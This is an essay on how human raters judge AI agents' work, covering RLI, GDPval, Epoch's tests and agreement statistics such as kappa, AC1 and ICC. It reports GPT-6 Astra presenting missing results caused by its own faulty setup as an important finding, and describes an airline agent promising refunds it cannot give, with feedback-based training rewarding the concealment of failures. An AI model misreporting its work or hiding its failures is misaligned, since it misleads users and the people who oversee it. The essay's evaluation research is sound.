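RLI's average of 11.4 minutes per rating is short for a project like the bathroom, for which the client supplied twelve files, including a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. If the agent and the professional each delivered perhaps four files, a rater who opened all twenty would have 34 seconds for each, with no time left to read the brief or write a justification.

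Raters don't have to open everything, since one decisive fault is enough. In eleven minutes, a rater can see whether the requested files exist and open, and whether the pictures look professional. Checking the floor plan's dimensions against the client's measurements would take most of that time.

However, a rater may need less than a minute to open the 3D model behind GPT-5.5's attractive picture. Mazeika and colleagues built an evaluation platform that runs in a web browser and displays dozens of file formats, so raters don't need to own the original software or know how to use it. They only have to think of opening the model, but someone who sees the picture first and likes it has little reason to. Telling raters to open every 3D file before looking at any picture would therefore probably help more than giving them another ten minutes.

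The platform also limits which projects the benchmark includes. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, for example, because raters cannot easily judge it in a browser, and they excluded projects whose files the platform could not readily display. Agents receive a list of the supported formats before they start. This is practical, but a real client may want a file in a format that RLI's raters can't open.

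At the 2025 pace, three ratings for each of 240 projects take about 137 hours per agent. At an hour per rating, they would take 720 hours. Giving the extra time only to deliverables that pass would take less. Fable 5 passed 38 projects in July 2026, so three experts could each re-examine those for an hour per project, adding 114 hours. Re-examining only the passes could only lower the score, so the evaluator should also re-examine a random sample of the failures, where a hurried rater may have rejected an unusual but good solution.

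### Epoch AI's own jobs

An organisation that tests agents on its own work, as Epoch AI has done several times, knows what the work is for. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. The agents failed all of his tasks. One agent, which had to move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website, transferred part of it to Substack but had serious trouble with the footnotes.

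In October 2026, Epoch tried again on a larger scale, with six models attempting 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, received roughly the context a new employee would get, and had one attempt without human help.

The standard was a rubric of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. Meeting all of them would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an AI agent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the points on average. They add that Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. The same results could therefore be reported as a 65% average score or a 0% acceptance rate.

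In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models. This would look like a finished experiment with a clear result to a generalist with a checklist. A rater needs some experience of running such experiments to suspect that the setup was at fault.

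Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it is reasonable for a list of jobs that people still have to do, but it hides some of the progress. If all tasks counted equally, adding one solved task to eleven that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%.

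*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. As with earlier models, none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

How much weight the results deserve depends partly on who rated the work. Hong and colleagues don't name the raters or mention blinding in their summary of the October round. If Epoch's staff were the raters, blinding would have been difficult because colleagues recognise each other's style. In one task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart and an Epoch designer produced a clean one, and staff could easily have told which was which. Employees may also be reluctant to conclude that a machine can do their job, although those at an AI research group might be biased the other way. Outsiders could re-rate some of the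 work with the same rubric, but they would lack the inside knowledge that makes this test interesting. The results show whether one demanding employer would accept the work, and other employers may have lower standards.

### Correcting a draft by an AI

Reading long records is tedious, so some evaluators have an AI model propose labels and ask people to correct them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, did this for 1,794 runs in which agents worked through a command line, a text interface for controlling a computer. One person would need more than 175 hours to read the runs' 63,000-plus steps at ten seconds each.

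Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and listed the evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed the complete run, checked the evidence and decided on every label. They settled their disagreements by discussion. For the 1,184 failed runs, the labels also marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median steps for these were about 7, 12 and 16 respectively.

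The two raters agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. Kappa measures agreement after discounting matches due to chance, and equals 1 when raters always agree. But both raters started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement through what psychologists call anchoring, the pull towards a suggested answer. If the draft puts the decisive error at step 7 and step 9 would be just as defensible, both raters can reasonably accept step 7, whereas two raters working from scratch might well choose different steps.

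Agreement can be misleading, because careless raters may agree more often than careful ones. Suppose the draft label is wrong in 200 of 1,000 runs, and two raters check it independently without changing any correct labels. If each rater notices half of the errors, they both correct 50 runs, both overlook 50, and disagree on 100. If each notices only a tenth, they both correct 2, both overlook 162, and disagree on just 36.

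| | Careful raters | Careless raters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels each rater gets right | 90% | 82% |
| Runs on which the raters agree | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong labels that both accept | 50 | 162 |

The careless raters agree more often because they make fewer changes. Discussion can't correct errors that both raters accept, since they have no disagreement to discuss.

The labels of Zhao and colleagues may still be good. Their raters read the whole run as well as the draft, and a model may spot a detail on step 40 that a tired person would skip. But we can't tell from the agreement figures how much the draft contributed. The choice of model may also matter, because one of the seven models behind the agents was Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Opus might find a related model's reasoning unusually convincing.

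The gap in ATBench between corrected and independent labels suggests anchoring, but different people labelled different sets of runs, so this was not a controlled experiment. Such an experiment would give raters a random mixture of runs with a draft, runs without one, and runs with an error planted in the draft. If raters correct only 15 of 50 planted errors, their approval of the remaining drafts is weak evidence that those drafts are correct. An evaluator without the resources for this could withhold the draft for a random tenth of the runs and report agreement on those separately.

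### Users as raters

An agent's users are the cheapest raters. They have already seen the result, they know what they wanted, and they eventually find out whether they got it, for example whether a hotel the agent chose was within walking distance. A company can ask them to confirm that a task succeeded, or compare how often they praise the agent with how often they complain.

Most users don't report whether the agent succeeded, so the company has to decide how to count them. If 300 of 1,000 users confirm a success, 100 report a failure and 600 don't answer, the success rate is 30% when the company counts missing answers as failures, 75% when it leaves them out, and 90% when it counts them as successes.

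Users also can't complain about a fault they haven't noticed. In this invented example, two agents each serve 1,000 users. One in ten satisfied users leaves praise, and three in ten dissatisfied users complain.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 600 | 500 |
| Failures that users notice | 400 | 250 |
| Failures that users overlook | 0 | 250 |
| Users who leave praise | 60 | 75 |
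| Users who complain | 120 | 75 |
| Praise as a share of all feedback | 33% | 50% |

An agent can get better feedback than another agent that does better work. For example, an airline's agent might promise refunds it can't give, and its customers would rate it highly because they wouldn't learn the truth until weeks later. Training agents on this feedback would reward them for hiding their failures.

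Other people are underrepresented in the data or missing from it. Someone who gave up on the agent after one bad experience leaves at most one complaint, while a satisfied customer can leave praise every day. People who never trusted the agent enough to try it leave no feedback, and a colleague who has to correct the agent's report leaves none unless the company asks.

Users also choose their own tasks. If they give their hardest problems to the agent they consider best, that agent will collect more complaints than a weaker one used only for easy tasks such as writing birthday greetings. A company can avoid this by assigning incoming requests to agents at random. To learn about users who leave no feedback, it can contact a random sample of users a week or two later, pay them to answer, and have an expert inspect the work the agent did for them. In the café owner's case, a lawyer would read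 the lease before she buys the roaster.

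## Measuring how far raters agree

When two people have rated the same runs, the simplest measure of their agreement is raw agreement, the share of runs to which they gave the same rating. Raw agreement can be high even if the raters cannot tell good work from bad, so most evaluators also report a coefficient that corrects for chance. Several such coefficients exist, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and poor on another.

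### Two lawyers and ten summaries

Suppose two lawyers each judge whether ten lease summaries are usable.

| | B: usable | B: not usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usable | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A: not usable | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They agree on eight summaries, so raw agreement is 80%. Some of that would occur even if neither had read a word. Lawyer A calls 80% of the summaries usable and lawyer B 60%. If both handed out their labels at random with these frequencies, they would both say "usable" in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of cases and both say "not usable" in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Chance agreement is therefore 56%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the raters cover:

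kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55

Kappa is 0 when raters agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Two lawyers who approve most summaries will often agree even if their ratings don't depend on what each summary says, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected from their approval rates alone.

Kappa does not show that the agent scores 80% with lawyer A and 60% with lawyer B. If the lawyers had instead disagreed once in each direction, both would have given the agent 70%, yet kappa would have been slightly lower, at 0.52. An evaluator who cares about the agent's score should look at the table before kappa.

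### Partial credit for near misses

Cohen's kappa counts every disagreement as complete. That suits "success" and "failure", but on a five-point scale a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Weighted kappa gives partial credit, with more credit for closer scores. With linear weights, two scores i and j on a scale of k points get a credit of 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1), which gives 0.75 for a 4 and a 5. Quadratic weights square the fraction, which raises that credit to 0.94. The evaluator then puts the average credit and the average credit expected by chance into the same formula as before.

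The choice of weights can change corrected agreement considerably. In RLI's comparisons between agents, raters gave identical answers 56.9% of the time and opposite answers 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33.0%, which is about what raters would reach if they used each answer equally often. On that assumption, corrected agreement is 0.35 without partial credit, 0.45 with linear weights and 0.54 with quadratic weights. If raters instead answered "equal" half of the time, the figure with linear weights would drop to 0.35. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the weights.

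### More raters, and gaps in the table

Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters to rate every run, whereas Fleiss' kappa compares pairs of ratings on each run, whoever gave them. If a run's three raters all agree, every pair matches and the run scores 1. If they split two to one, only one of the three pairs matches and the run scores ⅓. Suppose ten runs get three ratings each. Five are unanimous successes, two are unanimous failures, and three have two votes for success and one for failure. Average agreement is (7 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 80%. Of the 30 ratings, 70% are "success", so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.52.

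Fleiss' kappa still expects the same number of ratings for every run. In practice, raters fall ill, skip files that won't open, or join late. Krippendorff's alpha copes with such gaps and with any type of scale. In this example, three raters score four runs from 1 to 5:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Run 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Run 3 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Run 4 | 1 | – | – |

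Alpha works with disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same run, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the table. A distance function determines the size of each disagreement. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference.

Run 4 drops out because it has only one score, which leaves seven scores. The average squared difference is 0.57 within runs, weighting each run by its number of scores, and 3.81 among all seven scores. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.57 / 3.81 = 0.85. If the evaluator instead treats the scores as unordered labels, with a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for any mismatch, alpha is 0.29. It is lower because the raters never differ by more than one point, and these small differences now count as much as larger ones would.

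Alpha can be computed when some ratings are missing, but the result may be misleading. If raters skip the runs they find hardest, alpha measures agreement on the easier ones.

When two raters label every item, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa, but the two can differ because alpha pools the raters' frequencies, as Fleiss' kappa does, and corrects for small samples. James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of these measures, that they are equal in this case, which is nearly right. For the two lawyers, both happen to be 0.55, but with a thousand summaries in the same proportions, alpha would be 0.52 and Cohen's kappa would still be 0.55.

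### RLI's 94.4%

Mazeika and colleagues report that raters agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent had completed an RLI project, and describe this as high reliability. But almost every deliverable failed in 2025, and two raters who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they differ on which few deliverables to accept.

Agreement of 94.4% is less impressive if raters would often agree by chance. If q is the share of individual ratings that are "success" (the base rate), two raters would agree by chance in q² + (1 − q)² of cases. The following figures are illustrations that use assumed values of q and assume that 94.4% is the share of rater pairs with the same pass-or-fail verdict.

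| Ratings that say "success" (q) | Chance agreement | Kappa | "Success" ratings that a second rater would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |
| 41% | 51.6% | 0.88 | 93% |

Raters who can hardly recognise a success can have the same raw agreement as raters who almost always can. The last column, positive agreement, is probably the easiest to interpret. At q = 3%, a second rater would reject 14 out of 15 deliverables that the first accepted.

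The published results narrow down q for 2025. With three ratings per project, a split vote means that two of the three pairs disagree, so if 5.6% of all pairs disagreed, about 8.4% of projects had a split vote. The six agents passed 1.75% of projects on average. Depending on how many of those passes were unanimous, between 3.4% and 4.6% of single ratings were "success", which puts kappa between 0.14 and 0.36. This is a rough estimate, because the 94.4% agreement figure comes from a random subset of the projects and the researchers rechecked passes afterwards.

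The low kappa shows that the 94.4% agreement is weak evidence of how well the raters could recognise good work, because they had so little of it to rate. It doesn't show that they were careless, since they correctly agreed in rejecting failures such as an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one. The agreement target that Mazeika and colleagues set during training was also undemanding. They revised the instructions until raters agreed on at least 85% of a random subset, but at q = 5%, two people labelling at random would agree on 90.5%.

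Besides measuring agreement, the researchers re-examined every deliverable that raters had passed, and two of them rated a random deliverable from each of 50 projects themselves. They found no wrongly rejected work, so they conclude with 95% confidence that raters wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of deliverables. Across 240 projects, 5.8% is about 14 wrong rejections, while the best agent of 2025 passed six projects. The true number of wrong rejections is probably well below 14, but the check was too small to show that it was small compared with the agent's six passes.

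In July 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard still listed the 94.4% agreement figure, alongside a top score of 15.8%. Mazeika and colleagues had expected agreement to fall, so it needed to be measured again. Scale AI also attributes the 94.4% to the majority vote of three raters, but a vote only settles disagreements and cannot make raters agree more often.

Raw agreement can fall without the ratings getting worse. Suppose kappa was 0.41 in 2025 and stayed there while the share of "success" ratings rose from 5% to 41%, roughly the score that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2. Raw agreement would drop from 94.4% to 71%, even though the raters, judged by kappa, would be as good at telling successes from failures as before.

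### Coefficients that stay high

Many researchers regard kappa's behaviour at extreme base rates as a defect. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, provides a good example. Two people checked samples of the output, and in some samples one of them marked every item as correct, which made kappa exactly 0. If one rater accepts all 100 items and the other accepts 98, they agree on 98% of them, but the agreement expected by chance is also 1 × 0.98 = 98%, so kappa is 0.

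The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative to kappa called AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when the labels are balanced and approaches zero when one dominates, while kappa's estimate rises towards 100%. At q = 5%, RLI's 94.4% agreement gives an AC1 of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.41.

The gap is just as wide in real data. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Two people applied ten yes-or-no labels to 1,482 posts and agreed 94.9% of the time on average, almost the same as RLI's figure. AC1 was 0.93, while kappa and alpha were both around 0.51. AC1 and kappa converge when labels are balanced, as *DistressBench* (2026) found when three clinicians checked AI responses to people in crisis. On criteria for de-escalation,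 which the responses met about 45% of the time, kappa was 0.614 and AC1 was 0.623. On criteria for identification, which the responses met 75% of the time, the clinicians agreed in 75.1% of cases. AC1 was 0.604, but kappa works out at only about 0.34.

When labels are skewed, AC1 can be high even if raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each mark a random 5% of runs as successes, without looking at any of them, agree on 90.5% of runs and reach an AC1 of 0.90, although they cannot tell a success from a failure. AC1 is still usually considered more faithful than kappa for skewed labels. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* calls kappa "deflated" for rare labels and makes AC1 its main measure.

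AC1 roughly measures how often a second rater would give the same label, which may be all a user needs to know about a dataset in which nearly everything is acceptable. Kappa measures whether the raters can tell the runs apart. When successes are rare, an evaluator who wants to report how often an agent succeeds needs raters who can spot them, so a low kappa should worry the evaluator even when AC1 is high. It makes sense to report both, together with raw agreement, the base rate and positive agreement.

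Ordered scales raise the same problem. AC2 extends AC1 by giving partial credit for near matches. The appendix of *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of AI graders for legal searches, recommends AC2 because kappa and alpha shrink when one category dominates. AC2 and alpha can differ widely. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people scored German fact-checks on six qualities, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. Averaged over the six qualities, alpha was 0.157 and AC2 was 0.764. For the coherence of the justification, alpha was −0.043, although 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other.

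This happens when nearly all scores fall within a narrow range. If every text gets between 9 and 10, a half-point difference between two raters is as large as the difference between two texts, and alpha compares those two differences. AC2 with quadratic weights measures a disagreement against the whole scale. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of privacy labels for software, gives the credit for each pair of scores as 1 − (difference / range)², so a one-point difference on a ten-point range earns 0.99. The German ratings support the claim that the justifications were coherent on the whole, but not a ranking of one justification above another.

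### GDPval's 70.8%

GDPval's figure looks much worse than RLI's. Patwardhan and colleagues convert each expert's verdict into a score H, which is 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the professional's. They define the agreement between two experts as

1 − |H1 − H2|

so that a tie and a win count as half an agreement. The average over all pairs and models was 70.8%.

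Chance agreement again depends on how often each verdict occurs. If, for illustration, 60% of verdicts are losses, 10% are ties and 30% are wins, two experts with unrelated verdicts would differ by a full point in 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 36% of cases and by half a point in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The expected difference would be 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.45, so chance agreement would be 55%. Corrected agreement would be (0.708 − 0.55) / 0.45, or about 0.35.

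The severity ratings of GPT-5's failures provide a rough check on the corrected agreement of 0.35. In OpenAI's later figures, GPT-5 clearly won 35.5% of all comparisons. If second opinions were unrelated to first ones, about the same share of the severity ratings should have favoured GPT-5. Only 23% did, which is about 35% lower, almost exactly as expected with an agreement of 0.35. The match is partly luck, because the experts who rated severity could tell from the answer options that GPT-5 had lost the first time.

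Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a figure corrected for chance. They consider Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha "less directly applicable" because their scores are ordered. This is a fair objection to the plain versions of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, which would treat a tie and a win as a complete disagreement, but not to alpha, which accepts any distance function, including |H1 − H2|. Their measure is identical to the average credit in a linearly weighted kappa with three points, so correcting it for chance takes only one more line of arithmetic.

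A correction for chance would have been worth adding, because agreement in GDPval varies between models and is highest for the weakest ones. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that the work of weak models is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win. When a model loses most comparisons, experts agree more often by chance. With 85% losses, 5% ties and 10% wins, chance agreement is 78%, well above the average agreement experts reached across all models. If experts agreed 85% of the time on such a model, corrected agreement would be 0.31, slightly lower than the 0.35 for the average.

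Raw agreement was higher in RLI (94.4%) than in GDPval (70.8%) largely because almost all the work RLI's raters saw was bad. Under the assumptions above, corrected agreement is similarly modest in both, so the raw figures don't show that RLI's raters were more reliable.

### One rater or the average of several

Kappa and alpha usually describe single ratings. Evaluators often publish averages, which are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can describe either. It divides the variation in scores into the real differences between runs, the differences in strictness between raters, and everything else, and gives the share that comes from the runs:

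ICC for one rater = V_runs / (V_runs + V_raters + V_rest)

ICC for the average of k raters = V_runs / (V_runs + (V_raters + V_rest) / k)

Suppose rater A gives three runs 2, 3 and 4 points, and rater B gives them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the runs identically, and the correlation between their scores is 1. But the ICC for one rater is 0.67, because B scores each run a point higher. If 4 points count as a success, A passes one run and B passes two. Some versions of the ICC leave out V_raters and give 1 here. They are suitable for ranking runs when the same people rate every run, but not for deciding how many runs reach a fixed standard.

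If raters differ little in strictness, an evaluator can estimate the reliability of an average from the correlation r between single raters, using the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The mean correlation between two raters was 0.967. The formula then gives 9 × 0.967 / (1 + 8 × 0.967) = 0.996, the same as the ICC Tiwari reports for the average of all nine. These raters agreed so closely that their average was hardly more reliable than one rater's scores. The answers came from a very small, dated language model, so perhaps most were obviously good or obviously bad.

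Averaging matters more when single raters are less reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), at least three people graded how relevant each document was to a search. Alpha for a single rater was 0.571, and the ICC for the average was 0.802. Both values describe the same grades, though many readers would call the first mediocre and the second good. With a single-rater reliability of 0.35, as estimated for GDPval, the average of three experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.62, and the average of nine about 0.83.

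An evaluator can therefore raise the ICC of an average by adding as many raters as the budget allows. The average of twenty raters whose individual ratings correlate at only 0.2 also has an ICC of 0.83. That value is meaningful if the evaluator publishes averages of twenty ratings, but not if one of the raters then rates the remaining runs alone. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that raters share.

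### Agreement agent by agent

Most papers report one agreement coefficient for a whole dataset, but *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one per agent. Its dataset, OS-RecoveryEval, contains 619 failed runs in which agents worked with desktop programs and websites. One of ten graduate students in AI judged each run, and for three of the six agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs. The two students agreed as follows on whether the agent had completed the task.

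| Agent | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of successes implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 11% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 38% |

The last column follows from the other two. OpenCUA has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, because nearly all of its runs failed. EvoCUA's raw agreement is lower partly because its runs had more mixed outcomes. But its kappa is lower too, so the students also seem to have found its runs harder to judge.

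One pooled coefficient would have hidden this. Pooling can also produce a high kappa when raters agree no more than chance would predict on each agent's runs. Two raters might recognise each agent by its style and never check the work. Each independently calls a random 5% of one agent's runs successes, and a random 95% of the other's. For each agent separately, kappa is 0. When the runs are pooled, successes make up half of all ratings, so chance agreement falls to 50%. Raw agreement stays at 90.5%, and kappa rises to 0.81, even though the raters agree only on which agent they consider better.

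The agreement figures from Hu and colleagues leave out the three strongest agents, including GPT-5.5, which completed 85% of its tasks, whereas OpenCUA completed 5.1%. The figures also cover only the students' agreement on whether a run succeeded. The main text reports them in a passage about finding the decisive error in each run, but the appendix shows that they do not measure agreement on the step or type of that error. Raters usually find it much harder to identify an error's step and type than to judge success, as the labels in ATBench showed.

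### Choosing a coefficient

The design of an evaluation mostly determines which coefficient fits.

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two fixed raters, labels without an order | Cohen's kappa |
| Two fixed raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Same number of ratings per run, changing raters, labels without an order | Fleiss' kappa |
| Missing ratings, or changing raters on an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
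| One label or score dominates | AC1 or AC2, in addition to one of the above |
| Numerical scores, especially averages | ICC |

RLI's pass-or-fail verdicts call for Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. GDPval's ratings need alpha with a distance function that places a tie halfway between a win and a loss. An evaluator who uses the ICC should say whether it describes one rater or an average of several, and whether differences in raters' strictness count as disagreement.

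It is best to choose a coefficient before seeing the results, because someone who computes five and reports the highest will nearly always have a respectable figure. For example, for the two lawyers' ten summaries, AC1 is 0.66 and Cohen's kappa is 0.55.

### Thresholds

Most papers judge a kappa such as 0.55 against a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions, and James notes that researchers don't universally accept them. No calculation shows that an evaluation becomes trustworthy at 0.61. Medical researchers often ask for an ICC above 0.75.

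The verbal labels also depend on the coefficient. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a dataset for testing whether AI models can find events in videos, a second person repeated the quality checks. For the surgical videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782, which *AnyGroundBench* calls "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. If each check had two possible outcomes, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.2, on the border between "slight" and "fair". Landis and Koch wrote their scale for kappa, and AC1 is higher than kappa whenever one outcome dominates.

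How much agreement an evaluator needs depends on what the ratings are for. If agent A succeeds in 80% of its runs and agent B in 30%, moderately reliable raters will rank the two agents correctly. The same raters' judgments would be a poor basis for telling a customer that a particular run broke the rules.

Some agreement values are too low for any purpose. The clinicians in *DistressBench* also rated 492 responses as a whole, on how safe they were and whether they could be sent. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending, and the paper says that reliability "failed", which is more useful to a reader than an adjective from a table. The same clinicians agreed far better on narrower criteria, such as those for de-escalation, which suggests that the low agreement came partly from the broad questions.

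Tight deadlines can also inflate agreement, as James points out, by pushing raters towards superficial judgements.

### Intervals

A coefficient is an estimate from a limited number of runs. The two lawyers' kappa of 0.55 has a rough 95% confidence interval from nearly 0 to 1, so ten summaries are too few to show how well the lawyers agree. With 100 summaries in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.4 to 0.7.

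When successes are rare, even a large number of projects may not be enough to estimate kappa precisely. For example, suppose two raters each judge 240 projects and each rate 5% of them as successes. If they agree on 94.4% of the projects, kappa is 0.41, but its interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.67. If each rated half of the projects as successes, the same kappa would have an interval from 0.30 to 0.53. The first interval is wider because the estimate depends heavily on the dozen or so projects that each rater considered successes.

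Evaluators usually obtain such intervals by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws as many runs as the dataset contains, with replacement, and recomputes the coefficient. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The program must draw whole runs with all their ratings, because ratings of the same run are not independent. If agents attempted each task several times, it should draw whole tasks with all their runs, because raters who disagree about one attempt at a task will probably disagree about the next.

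## Turning several ratings into one label

Even raters who usually agree will disagree about some runs, but most evaluators want a single label for each run. Suppose three lawyers rate the worst fault in a lease summary from 0 (none) to 3 (serious). Two of them give it a 1. The third notices that the summary counts the notice period from the wrong date, and gives it a 3. The label is 1 if the evaluator uses a majority vote, 1.7 if they take the average, and 3 if they take the most severe rating.

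The best rule depends on why the lawyers disagree. A majority vote works well if mistakes are rare and each lawyer makes different ones. An average suits scores that vary slightly at random, but it turns a 0 and a 3 into 1.5, which neither lawyer would defend. Taking the most severe rating makes sense if lawyers overlook real faults more often than they object to imaginary ones. In this case, looking up the date in the lease would settle the question better than any of these rules.

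### A majority of three

Suppose each of RLI's three raters wrongly passes 3% of failed runs, and their mistakes are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a run doesn't make another's more likely. The majority wrongly passes a run if two or three raters do:

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ = 0.0026

That is 0.26%, less than a tenth of a single rater's error rate.

Now suppose that 2% of failed runs have a fault that all three raters overlook, such as a crude 3D model behind an attractive picture. Each rater independently passes about 1% of the remaining failed runs by mistake, so each still wrongly passes 3% overall. The majority vote now wrongly passes 2.03%, nearly eight times as many as before. If the raters share all their mistakes, the majority vote wrongly passes 3%, the same as a single rater. Even if one rater opened the 3D file and saw the fault, the other two would outvote that rater.

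AI judges share many of their mistakes, as Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

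effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 pairs, where fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

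People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, three labels would be worth about 2.3 to 2.6. But these figures overstate how independent people's labels are, because a mistake that most of the 100 people made would have counted as the correct answer.

### Asking a third person, or talking it over

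An evaluator can save money by starting with two raters and asking a third only when they disagree. The final label is the same as in a three-person majority vote. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 18% of runs, so each run needs 2.18 ratings on average instead of 3, and the final label is right 97.2% of the time.

Disputed runs are probably harder than average. If the third person is right about only 70% of them, the final labels are 93.6% correct. Adjudication therefore works best when the third person knows more than the first two or has more time, for example a senior lawyer who reads the disputed clause. Showing this person both justifications saves time, although a well-written justification can persuade even when it is wrong.

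Discussion works well when one rater has noticed something the other missed. In the airline example, the rater who saw the false promise of a refund can point to the line in the record, and the other will probably change their label. If they disagree about whether a logo looks professional, neither can point to evidence like that, and the more senior or more stubborn rater may win.

Evaluators should calculate agreement from the ratings that people gave before any discussion. After discussion, agreement is close to 100% whatever the quality of the rating scheme. The raters may also have settled on an interpretation that isn't in the written rules, so new raters who had only those rules would agree less.

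*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) kept the two stages separate. The benchmark stops an agent's run at a risky moment and asks a model for its next thought and action. To test the benchmark's automated graders, three people from a pool of six independently labelled each item in a sample of the answers, without seeing the graders' labels. Depending on the item, they judged how clearly the model had recognised the risk, what type of action it chose, or whether the action was safe.

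The researchers kept 243 of the 251 items. All three people agreed on 165 of these, two out of three agreed on 67, and all three chose different labels for 11. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases and stored the final labels separately, leaving the originals unchanged. Average agreement between two people was 77.1%. Overwriting each minority label with the majority's would have raised this to 95% without changing the final labels.

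Shang and colleagues also explain why they dropped the other eight items, which matters because dropping disputed items can raise agreement. Four had no clear user request, three contained an action that fitted several categories, and one contained a thought that did. The disagreement over the four unclear scenarios revealed a fault in the benchmark, and the researchers removed them from it, along with others that had the same problem.

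### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their estimated error rates. They originally meant it to recover patients' true answers from inconsistent records, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method estimates the correct labels and the error rates together, so nobody needs to know the correct labels in advance.

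Suppose three raters judge 40 runs:

| Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Number of runs | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 20 | success |
| fail | pass | pass | 4 | success |
| fail | fail | pass | 6 | failure |
| fail | pass | fail | 6 | failure |
| fail | fail | fail | 4 | failure |

1. Start from the majority labels, which give 24 successes and 16 failures.
2. Compare each rater with these labels. A fails 4 of the 24 successes (17%) and all 16 failures. B and C each pass all the successes, but also 6 of the 16 failures (37.5%).
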